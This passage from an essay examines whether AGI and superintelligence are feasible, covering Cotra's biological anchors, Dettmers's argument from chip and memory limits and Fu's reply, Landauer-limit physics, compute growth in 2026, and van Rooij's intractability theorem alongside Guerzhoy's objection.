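Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his analysis in a 2020 draft report forecasting the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. According to a guide by the research institute Epoch AI, her framework treats computing as the main bottleneck. She used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, to estimate how much computing it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020.

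The lifetime anchor is the computing a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years, or about a billion seconds. Cotra's median was much higher, about 10²⁸ FLOP according to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. CeSIA notes that human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Cotra gave this anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast.

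At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts the computation done by the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolutionary history, as Ahuja and Schmidt describe in a 2023 review of it. Cotra put it at about 10⁴¹ FLOP, though Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives 10⁴⁵. Most of Cotra's other anchors estimate the computation needed to train a model that takes about as much computing to run as a brain does. They differ in how far ahead the model has to plan, from seconds to years.

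Training runs have grown enough since 2020 to test the lifetime anchor. GPT-3, the most advanced model of that year, took about 10²³ FLOP. Astral Codex Ten puts the growth since then at 3.6-fold a year, so a leading run in 2026 would use about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Better algorithms have also made each operation about three times as useful every year, so matching that run with 2020 methods would take about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is more than Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor, yet whether anyone has built AGI is still in dispute. The anchor therefore looks too low, as Cotra implied by giving it little weight. One likely reason is that evolution has already shaped a baby's brain at birth, while a model starts training with random numbers.

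The evolution anchor, at 10⁴¹ FLOP, is still about 500 trillion times the 2026 run, or 700 billion times after allowing for better algorithms. Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that even her high-end anchors would probably become affordable this century if models kept growing and improving at the rates she expected.

### Would repeating evolution be enough?

The evolution anchor is not a safe upper limit, because a computer that repeated all of evolution's work might still not produce human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explain why in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* Suppose that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life. Everyone who can ask how easily it evolves will still live on a planet where it did. Our own existence is therefore no sign that intelligence evolves easily. If it took extraordinary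 luck, a computer that repeated the process would almost certainly fail.

The strength of this objection depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which philosophers have not settled. One proposal, the self-indication assumption, is to favour theories with more observers. It supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would be far more observers if most planets with life produced them. Some people distrust the assumption because it leads to that conclusion with almost no evidence. Shulman and Bostrom find that on the main alternatives, intelligence could still be exceedingly hard to evolve, although the fossil and biological record rules out many specific versions of this view.

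In slides on the same question, Shulman points out that octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved fairly high intelligence from a flatworm-like common ancestor. Human-level intelligence may also evolve easily from such an ancestor. But the step from a crow's or a chimpanzee's intelligence to ours may have been improbable, or the luck may have come earlier, in an ancestor whose nervous system happened to be easy to extend.

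Shulman and Bostrom also estimated how much computing it would take to repeat evolution. They put the number of neurons in the world's insects at about 10²⁴, raised that to 10²⁵ to allow for other animals, and assumed that a billion years of evolution would be simulated in one year. They concluded that this would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s for the whole year. The lower figure seems about a thousand times too small, since their inputs give 10³⁴. A year at 10³⁴ FLOP/s comes to 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, close to Cotra's anchor.

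Engineers would not have to repeat all of evolution, though. Much of natural selection went into traits such as immune systems, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste could save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and saw no good way to choose between these figures. Their total could also be too low, because it leaves out the simulated animals' environment, which might take far more computing than their brains if it were realistic. Given this uncertainty, the evolution anchor cannot establish that training a superintelligence is feasible. Nor would a high estimate rule it out, since AI developers do not train their models by repeating evolution.

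### How the forecast turned out

Cotra combined her anchors with trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms to reach a central date for transformative AI in the 2050s. By 2022 she had moved it to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, she largely predicted the growth in AI spending and the fall in the price of computing, and her biggest mistake was her forecast for algorithms. She expected them to improve by about 30% a year, but the measured rate for leading models was about 200%, a difference that compounds to a factor of 150 over six years.

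Cotra's main source on how fast algorithms improve was a study of image classifiers. By 2019, matching a leading network from 2012 took 44 times less computing, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but had no transformative system to improve. She said that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had studied least. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where there is more room for improvement.

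The size of this one error shows how fragile such forecasts are. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a revision of the model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, with a median date of 2043. In 2025 John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's version, and the date moved to 2030. This forecast still assumes that enough computing, used well enough, produces AGI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had rejected the whole method in 2021. He distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculations irrelevant before the 2050s. According to *Bio Anchors*, an online summary of the debate, he did offer a rough anchor of his own, placing the computing needed for training somewhere between that of evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and that of a human childhood, in which an intelligent mind learns as much as it can from its experience.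 On the figures above, that range covers some 17 orders of magnitude, so it rules out very little.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that no such new approach had appeared by 2026 and that progress had been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky expected earlier dates because he thought either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find better ones, and existing methods did advance much faster than Cotra predicted. His distrust of biological comparisons also counts against the pessimists, because if the number of operations in a brain is a poor guide to when machines will match it, a very large number is weak evidence that they never will.

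## Dettmers and the limits of chips and power

In 2015 Tim Dettmers thought that a machine might not match the brain until after 2100. His *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published in December 2025, makes an argument that does not depend on estimating the brain's computing power. He asked readers to judge claims about AGI and superintelligence against "the physical reality of computation". By then he was an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, working on methods that let large AI models run on small machines. OODA Loop's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* quotes him calling the usual thinking on the subject "not just optimistic, but fundamentally flawed".

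Dettmers argues that moving data uses more of a computer's resources than doing arithmetic, and that each further gain in AI takes more resources than the one before. He also says that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, reached their best performance for the money around 2018. He therefore concludes that scaling, or improving AI by giving it more computing power, can continue for only one or two more years.

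### Why moving data is expensive

A processor can only work on data that is physically close to it. It keeps a little data in a cache, a small memory beside the arithmetic circuits, and the rest further away. A larger memory takes up more space, so its contents are on average further away and slower to fetch. Dettmers uses the levels of cache on a chip to illustrate this, according to a reader on frontpage, which mirrors discussions from the technology forum Hacker News.

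Reading 64 bits from an 8-kilobyte block of on-chip memory takes about 0.64 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and 0.3 nanoseconds. Reading them from a 256-megabyte memory built from such blocks takes 58 picojoules and 12.3 nanoseconds. Almost all of the increase comes from sending signals 15 millimetres each way. Nvidia's H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules per operation at its rated speed and power, so one read from the larger memory uses about as much energy as 80 operations.

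Language models require a lot of data movement. They write their answers one token at a time, and as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, the chip must read all of the model's parameters and its entire stored record of the conversation for every token. If a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, an H100, which reads its main memory at about 3.35 terabytes a second, takes 21 milliseconds to read them all. The arithmetic for each token requires about 140 billion operations, two per parameter, which the chip could finish in 0.14 milliseconds. With a single user, its arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time. Companies reduce this idle time by answering many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters serves them all.

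The problem comes from the von Neumann architecture, which keeps memory and processing apart. A brain stores and processes information in the same places. It is also a physical object, subject to the same laws as a chip, so the difficulty of moving data does not make human-level intelligence impossible in principle. Several readers on frontpage made this objection. One of them defended Dettmers, saying that he meant present computer hardware and that nobody would build a biological computer in our lifetimes. That defence is reasonable, but it makes the claim much weaker than the essay's title.

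### Rising costs and slower chips

A reader on frontpage quotes Dettmers's rule for progress in AI: "If you want to get linear improvements, you need exponential resources". Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its data and the computing used to train it, explain why. Researchers measure performance by the loss, which Asterisk magazine describes as how far a model's predictions were from reality. If the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing, then ten times as much computing reduces that part by 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much (2²⁰).

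Loss is not the same as ability, though. A small fall in loss might enable a model to solve a new kind of problem, or it might make no difference to its users.

Exponential costs are bearable while computing gets exponentially cheaper. For decades it did, because engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. According to Asterisk, the trend has already stalled by some measures and is approaching fundamental limits by others.

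Dettmers's date of 2018 is harder to accept. The H100 of 2022 does about eight times as much arithmetic per second as the V100 of 2017 and uses 700 watts to the V100's 300, so it does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per joule. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, which would make it about 17 times higher in 2025 than in 2018.

But some of these gains cannot be repeated. Chip designers have made AI faster by storing numbers less precisely, in 16 bits, then 8, then 4. Each halving roughly doubles a chip's arithmetic speed, but only two halvings remain between 4 bits and 1. Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. The H100 reads its main memory less than four times as fast as the V100 did, so its circuits spend more of their time waiting for data.

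Dettmers also requires AGI to do physical work, according to a reader's summary on frontpage, and he doubts that developers can gather enough experience from robots to train it. A program that surpassed every mathematician but couldn't do physical work would therefore not be AGI. It would not be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition either, but most people would think it strange to say that AI had stopped advancing.

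### Fu's reply

Dan Fu replied a week later with an essay called "Yes, AGI Can Happen". Fu teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and is a vice-president of Together AI, which sells computing for AI and so has a financial interest in the answer. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he accepts that the constraints are real but argues that today's systems are far from reaching them.

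Fu's main evidence is that AI developers use only a small part of their hardware's capacity. Training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often use only about 20% of the arithmetic capacity of their chips, and running finished models often uses less than 10%. Fu expects the next tenfold improvement to come from better software designed together with the hardware, with help from training in 4-bit numbers.

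The arithmetic supports a gain of about that size. Going from 20% to full use would multiply useful computing by five, and going from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers would roughly double it again. No real system reaches full use, so these two changes could give at most about a tenfold gain in training. The possible gain is larger when running models, where a chip at 5% use could in theory do 20 times as much.

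Fu's figures and Dettmers's complaint partly describe the same problem, because a chip waiting for data counts as underused. Fu and Dettmers disagree about whether programmers can do much about it. Answering many users at once already helps, as does storing parameters in fewer bits, which leaves the chip less to read.

Dettmers has since provided some of the best evidence for Fu's side. *dlab Open Source Week* (Dettmers, September 2026) describes software from his laboratory that stores a model at 1.5 bits per parameter instead of 16. He reports that a 35-billion-parameter model ran on a Mac at 450 tokens a second with high-quality output. A 125-billion-parameter model needs 250 gigabytes at 16 bits but only about 23 gigabytes at 1.5, so it fits on a 24-gigabyte desktop graphics card. These are his own results, and they apply to running models, not training them.

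Astral Codex Ten estimated that the computing used in leading training runs grows 3.6-fold a year. At that pace, even a full tenfold gain would last less than two years. Fu also argues that models lag behind hardware. Those in use at the end of 2025 had been trained on older chips, and the effect of clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs was not yet visible. Catching up would add to the time left, but developers can get that gain only once.

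Dirk Bruere (2025), also commenting under the essay, complained that it ignored memristors, electronic components that store a value as a resistance and can do arithmetic where the data is stored. Supporters hope memristors will lead to chips that are orders of magnitude more efficient. A reader on frontpage pointed out that companies could buy more GPUs and connect them better even if individual GPUs stopped improving.

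By January 2026 the two men disagreed more about AI's limits than about its uses. In their debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said that AI agents could already help write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that control how a chip works, which he considered one of the hardest tests. Dettmers told listeners to use agents or be left behind.

### How far physics lets chips improve

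Physics sets a limit on ordinary computing, but chips are far from reaching it. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, calculated the minimum heat a computer gives off when it erases one bit.

A simple model of a bit is a single gas particle in a box at temperature T. The particle is in the left half for 0 and in the right half for 1. To erase the bit, a machine has to leave the particle on the left wherever it started. It can do this by slowly pushing in a piston from the right until only the left half remains. Compressing a one-particle gas from volume V to V/2 at a constant temperature takes this much work:

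W = kT ln(V ÷ (V/2)) = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The particle's average energy depends only on the temperature, so it has not changed, and all of the work leaves the box as heat. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, the result is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

A better mechanism could not avoid this heat loss. Erasing a bit reduces the memory's possible states from two to one, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, so at temperature T they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat.

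In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) calculate how many operations per joule the limit allows. They wrote the paper for Forethought, a research organisation, and present it as a rough note with conclusions in which they have limited confidence. One joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it loses 8, and they allow 10 to cover the intermediate steps. That gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They put current hardware at about 10¹³, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, so the limit is about 20 million times higher.

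Present types of chip will not reach the Landauer limit. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the energy efficiency of these chips could improve about 200-fold. Genewein and colleagues put growth in computing per dollar at 1.5-fold a year. If energy efficiency rose at the same rate, a 200-fold gain would take 13 years, and reaching the Landauer limit would take 37.

The calculation also counts only the bits lost in arithmetic and omits the energy used to fetch the numbers, which is Dettmers's main concern. Reading from the 256-megabyte memory takes nearly a picojoule per bit, about 300 million times the Landauer limit. A chip that approached the limit in its arithmetic but kept today's wiring would save much less energy than the calculation suggests.

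The brain shows that a physical system can be more energy-efficient than current chips. If Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is right, a 20-watt brain does the equivalent of 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, including the energy it uses to move signals. That is about 35 times the efficiency of an H100, but only five times the figure Davidson and colleagues use for current hardware.

Reversible computing might go beyond the Landauer limit, because the limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate loses information because it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of the other three input pairs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. One such gate takes two bits, leaves the first alone and flips the second if the first is 1. Applying it again restores the original pair.

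A reversible computer could work out an answer, copy it, and then run backwards to clear its working memory without erasing anything. In practice it would need extra circuits to hold the intermediate results and would have to run slowly, because fast switching wastes energy for other reasons. Davidson and colleagues think reversible computing could conceivably raise the ceiling, but they do not include it in their totals.

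### What else could grow

Better chips are only one way to get more out of computing. Davidson and colleagues also estimate how far software could improve and how many more chips the world could power. They deliberately leave out regulation, diminishing returns and other obstacles that could slow progress long before it reached a physical limit.

| Source of gain | Estimated room for growth | Main assumptions |
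|---|---|---|
| Software | About 10¹³, within a range of 10⁹ to 10¹⁷ | Training starts out 10⁵ times less efficient than human learning, which better data and algorithms could in turn surpass by 10⁴ to 10¹² |
| Chip technology | About 200 with present types of chip, or 3 million at the Landauer limit | Ten bit erasures per operation, without reversible computing |
| Chip production on Earth | 300,000 | AI's share of electricity grows 100-fold, and solar power increases the energy supply 3,000-fold |
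| Chip production in space | A further billion | Solar collectors capture all of the sun's output |

The gains available on Earth, rounded down and multiplied together, come to 24 orders of magnitude. Capturing the sun's entire output would bring the total to 33.

The software estimate is the largest and the least certain. Its first part compares the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime with the 10²⁹ FLOP that Davidson and colleagues expected a future model, GPT-6, to use in training, and assumes that each operation would be about equally useful in both. If a leading training run in 2026 used closer to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as Astral Codex Ten's growth rate implies, the gap shrinks from five orders of magnitude to about two. The software estimate then ranges from 6 to 14 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 10. The second part is a judgement about how much better a learning system could be than the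 brain. Davidson and colleagues point out that people spend little of their lives in focused study, that evolution searches blindly, and that brains have to meet biological constraints. These are good reasons to expect some improvement, but they are not enough to calculate how much.

Nobody would want to reach the limit for energy on Earth. The world uses about 20 terawatts, and 3,000 times that is about a third of all the sunlight that strikes the planet. Solar panels would have to cover most of its surface, including the oceans. Even if the world's energy supply didn't grow at all, AI could use a hundred times as much electricity as in early 2025, when it used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's supply.

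### The forecast after one year

Dettmers's "one or two years" end in December 2026 and December 2027. Computing capacity has so far kept growing quickly. In March 2026 Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, discussed a forecast by his chip research firm, SemiAnalysis, that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft would together invest $600 billion that year. His interviewer calculated that this was enough to rent nearly 50 gigawatts of computing for a year. Much of the money was for data centres that would open later, and he guessed that OpenAI and Anthropic would together add about 4 gigawatts in 2026.

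In October SemiAnalysis reported 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and predicted that 50 would be added in 2027, equal to about 4% of US generating capacity. If the prediction is right, growth will be faster in the second year of Dettmers's forecast than in the first. The firm was less sure about 2028, and by November it considered a long freeze on permits in Texas the biggest risk to American construction. A permit freeze would stop building as effectively as a power shortage, but a government can lift it.

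Chips and memory are scarcer than electricity. Patel expected a severe shortage of memory, but did not expect power to hold back growth in the United States. He thought that by 2030 the tightest constraint would be ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. In February PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead* (2026) reported that TSMC, which makes at least 90% of the world's most advanced chips, seemed close to full capacity. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google AI Studio, guessed in the article that the gap between demand and supply was growing by a single-digit percentage every day. He can't have meant this as a lasting trend, since even 1% a day would multiply the gap by 38 in a year. According to an internal Google slide mentioned in the article, the company's AI computing had to double every six months, which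 would be a thousandfold increase in five years.

These shortages mean that companies want to grow faster than their suppliers can, but they don't show that scaling has ended. Patel also argued that an H100 was worth more in 2026 than three years earlier, which fits both sides of the debate. An old chip should have lost its value if new ones had improved enormously, but better software could also have raised its value by letting it do more useful work.

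Money may limit growth in computing before physics does. If spending of $600 billion grew at the recent rate of about 2.5-fold a year, it would exceed the world's annual output within six years. Investors were already uneasy in December 2026, when TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported that Anthropic's stock market flotation had gone badly amid fears of an AI bubble and that its debt was likely to receive a junk rating. Spending growth will therefore have to slow at some point, as Dettmers expects, though probably later than he says.

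### More computing and more capable AI

These figures don't measure what AI can do. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) describes a very large model that had been hard to train, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Sam Altman called it "magic". Two months later OpenAI announced it would withdraw the model, and by July the public could no longer use it. Computing had grown a great deal, but evidently too few people found the model worth its cost.

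Capability then improved quickly by other means. Developers trained models to reason step by step, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. By September 2026, according to Huxiu's figures, GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks of about 12 hours on its own only half the time, and was reliable only on much shorter ones. This improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress was about to stop, but it is weaker evidence against Dettmers's claim about chips, because much of it came from new training methods.

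The price of a given level of ability also kept falling, and a model that needed a rack of data-centre chips can later run on a desktop machine like the one Dettmers describes. These savings help users straight away, but they help to build a superintelligence only if they carry over to systems more capable than any that exist.

Growth in one year does not prove that growth will continue the next. In 2024 the newsletter AI as Normal Technology warned that a trend line gives no sign that it is about to flatten. Processor speeds stopped rising in the 2000s and aircraft speeds in the 1970s, both largely because companies decided that going faster was not worth the money. The newsletter said that language models might have "a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left", or that scaling might already be over. Scaling was not over. At 3.6-fold a year, training runs have since grown about 25-fold,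 which uses up well over half of those orders of magnitude.

### A delay or a ceiling

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows roughly elevenfold a year, with hardware contributing only a factor of 1.5. If Dettmers is right about chips and that contribution disappears, the growth would still be 7.5-fold. If spending stopped growing too, better algorithms alone would give threefold growth, and a tenfold gain would take about two years instead of one. This slowdown would ruin many business plans and upset most forecasts, but it would not prevent a superintelligence from being built eventually.

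The calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate. This is doubtful, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing. People living through a long enough delay might be unable to tell it from a permanent limit.

AI might speed up its own development instead. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops, in which AI improves its software, designs better chips, or helps to build more of them. Both chip loops have to wait for factories, but software could keep improving on existing hardware, by up to 13 orders of magnitude by their estimate. According to the reader's summary on frontpage, Dettmers argues that AI could not improve itself into a superintelligence, because every round of improvement would need more computing.

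In the September post, Dettmers says that work which used to take his group a year of engineering and experiments now takes weeks or even days with AI agents. He asked an agent to find a fresh research problem in bioinformatics, a field he knows little about, and to work on it using a machine in his laboratory. In about two hours, it developed what he considers the best method of its type and found faults in the data researchers use to test such methods. The method did not beat the best overall results, which came from expensive trained models. Nobody outside the laboratory seems to have checked these claims. If they are accurate, research can speed up a good deal without more chips, although a person still decided what the agent should look for.

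Computation certainly has physical limits, and Sequoia Capital's *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion* points out that any superintelligence would be a physical object subject to them. Nobody knows how much intelligence those limits allow. In the scaling example above, all 24 of the orders of magnitude that Davidson and colleagues find on Earth would reduce the removable part of a model's loss only about 16-fold. No one has worked out what loss a superintelligence would have, so this reduction could be far more than one needs or far too little.

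## The proof that human-like learning is intractable

The limits Dettmers describes are physical, and better engineering might ease them. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved mathematically that no machine can learn to behave like a person in any practical amount of time, whatever hardware it runs on. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so they do not claim that a human-like machine is impossible in principle. But they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle, to make the point that this does not make such a machine feasible in practice.

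### The AI-by-Learning problem

The paper describes a hypothetical engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour. Each item pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Ingenia can collect more pairs whenever needed and use any training method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program that behaves roughly as people do.

To make this precise, van Rooij and colleagues write each situation s as a string of n bits and each behaviour as a shorter or longer string of bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. The distribution D determines how often each pair comes up in the data. The problem they call AI-by-Learning is then as follows. Given a number K and a way of sampling from D, find a program no longer than K, for an algorithm A, which with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

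Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program responds to a random situation as a person might. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the score for guessing at random, ε(n) is how much the program must beat that score by, and δ(n) is the chance that training works. Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny and shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n.

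Van Rooij and colleagues set this standard very low on purpose. If 4 out of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like, random guessing succeeds 0.39% of the time. For situations of 100 bits and a margin of 1/n², the program would have to succeed 0.40% of the time. They reason that if meeting even this standard is intractable, building a good imitation of a person from the messy data that real engineers have must be at least as hard.

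### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance, whose hardness follows from work by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara in 2022. The task is to decide which of two cases holds, given a size k, samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, and a promise that one of the cases is true. Either some fast program of size k or less always predicts y correctly from x, or no program of that size, fast or slow, does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

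Suppose that a fast learning method M could solve AI-by-Learning. It could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance in four steps:

1. Give M the samples, treating each x as a situation and each y as the human response to it, and set K equal to k.
2. Test the program that M produces on new samples, counting how often it predicts y.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program does clearly better than half, and "chance" if it doesn't.

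If a perfect program exists, M will eventually produce one that beats a coin toss by a measurable margin. For n = 10,000 and a margin of 1/n, that program is right 50.01% of the time, which a few hundred million tests can distinguish from 50%. If no good program exists, then by definition even the best program has an advantage of only about 10⁻³⁰ at this size (taking √n as the exponent), which is far too small for the tests to detect.

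Each step takes polynomial time, so M would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so M cannot exist. This conclusion assumes that NP-hard problems have no fast methods, even ones that make random choices, which is almost universally believed but unproved. Van Rooij and colleagues call the result the Ingenia Theorem.

### From the theorem to real AI

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. More hardware would not help, because the resources needed would outgrow any supply, and few computer scientists expect even quantum computers to solve NP-hard problems quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues extend the conclusion to language, reasoning and perception, since each of these abilities can deal with an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that engineers could not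 build a mind piece by piece, because quickly making the pieces and putting them together would be a fast method for building the whole, which their proof rules out.

They call existing AI systems "decoys" that seem human in casual use but are "wrong in exponentially many situations", and they argue that anyone who finds one very human-like has not tested it hard enough. They even say that today's systems fail to meet the theorem's standard. This is hard to believe, because the standard is so low. Five random letters spell "Paris" about once in 12 million tries, so a chatbot that usually names the capital of France has beaten chance by a huge margin.

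Defenders of the proof can correctly reply that intractability concerns what happens as situations get longer, so success on short ones doesn't guarantee success on long ones. But NP-hardness alone does not determine the length at which learning becomes infeasible, so the theorem can't establish that the situations people deal with are too long for a machine to learn.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the more basic problem that D has two meanings. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a fast program could generate. In the first step of the reduction, M receives samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have no connection with people. A method that could learn human behaviour might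 fail on these samples, and then there would be no contradiction.

According to Guerzhoy, the appendix to the 2024 paper requires a method that works "regardless of the distribution". The proof succeeds with that requirement, but it then concerns learning any pattern that a fast program can generate. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some of these patterns cannot be learned efficiently.

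To show the flaw in the proof, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels", the labels attached to a large collection of photographs. The mathematics doesn't change, so the proof would also show that learning to label these photographs is intractable. Yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. To rule out the objection that this success was a fluke, he adds a task that is certainly easy, which is learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

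Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can use. For example, a chess player's moves follow the rules of chess, and most strings of letters are not sentences anyone would write. Guerzhoy contrasts this with the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover it. A fast program can produce such output, but nobody has shown that people's natural behaviour includes anything like it.

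A defender of the proof might answer that people can carry out scrambling procedures with pen and paper. Guerzhoy doubts that this reply works. If the data include what the person wrote down along the way, the procedure becomes easier to learn. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, other people couldn't learn to predict the result either, so a machine's failure to do so would be of little interest.

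He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because some puzzles in its class are hard. Satisfying many logical conditions at once is NP-hard in general, but a computer can solve the problem quickly when each condition involves only two variables.

Van Rooij and colleagues stress that a fast program must be able to generate the distribution D. Guerzhoy says van Rooij made the same point on social media, and replies that this limit still allows distributions that look nothing like human behaviour. Van Rooij and Guest maintain the claim in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where they cite the theorem again and still describe AI systems as decoys.

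The theorem shows that no fast method can learn every pattern of a very broad kind. Guerzhoy is right that the conclusion about AI also depends on human behaviour being one of the hard patterns. Nobody has proved that it is, though Guerzhoy acknowledges that nobody has disproved it either.

Children give us a reason to doubt the premise, because they learn to talk and behave like the people around them within a few years, from a limited sample of what those people do. But evolution has given children's brains an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to expect some patterns rather than others. Childhood therefore shows that human behaviour can be learned from the right starting point, but not that engineers can find one. They have found good starting points for narrower tasks. For example, the networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had a design suited to natural images.

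Van Rooij and colleagues also draw a weaker conclusion, that AGI is not inevitable. They argue that anyone who calls it inevitable must already have a fast method that provably finds it. This requirement is too strict, since people can have good evidence that a project will succeed without a proof. But they are right that something can be possible in principle without being feasible.

Even a sound proof would have only limited bearing on superintelligence. AI-by-Learning is about imitation, so a chess program that played better than any person could fail the test because it made moves no person would make. Bostrom's definition requires a system to perform better than people, whether or not it behaves like them. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and a model trained this way can find solutions that no dataset contains.

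*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), a paper on Guerzhoy's website, sorts the main arguments of this type by the limit they appeal to, such as uncomputability or unlearnability. It concludes that even those that can be put into mathematical form are "far from admitting proof". The two common reasons are that the results cover only the worst case and that cognitive science does not yet have the definitions a proof would need. The paper still recommends putting the arguments in mathematical form, because this reveals hidden assumptions. The confusion about D, for example, would have been much harder to find in an argument made only in words.

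### The travelling salesman in practice

The travelling-salesman problem shows how much harder a problem can be in the worst case than in practice. For n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 possible round trips, where (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. Dividing by two avoids counting the same trip in both directions. Ten cities allow 181,440 trips. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶, and a computer that checked a billion trips a second would need almost two years to check them all. For 30 cities, it would need 140 trillion years.

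A method that Held and Karp published in 1962 is much faster, even in the worst case. It stores the best way of covering each group of cities and builds longer routes from shorter ones. It takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities, so the same computer could solve any 30-city problem in about 16 minutes. But the number of steps still grows exponentially, which makes a hundred cities infeasible.

Practical solvers have handled much larger problems. According to the essayist Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, researchers have found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities, more than three times the 24,978 places in the Swedish record. The number of possible tours for that many cities has more than 386,000 digits. By 2007 researchers had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. That would add less than five kilometres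 to a journey of 10,000 kilometres.

These programs do so well because real maps have structure. On a flat map, for instance, a route that crosses itself is never the shortest, because uncrossing it always saves distance. A solver can therefore improve a poor route by repeatedly replacing a few of its links. To prove that a route is the best, it calculates a lower limit on the length of the routes in each of many families, and discards every family whose limit is no shorter than the route it already has. Somebody could still construct a set of distances on which all these methods fail, but they seldom fail on the distances between real towns.

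Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances now provide most of the benefits that a fast method for NP problems would bring, but that cryptographic codes remain unbreakable. Human behaviour was not designed to be hard to learn, unlike these codes, which cryptographers design to have no structure that an attacker can use.

### No free lunch and the halting problem

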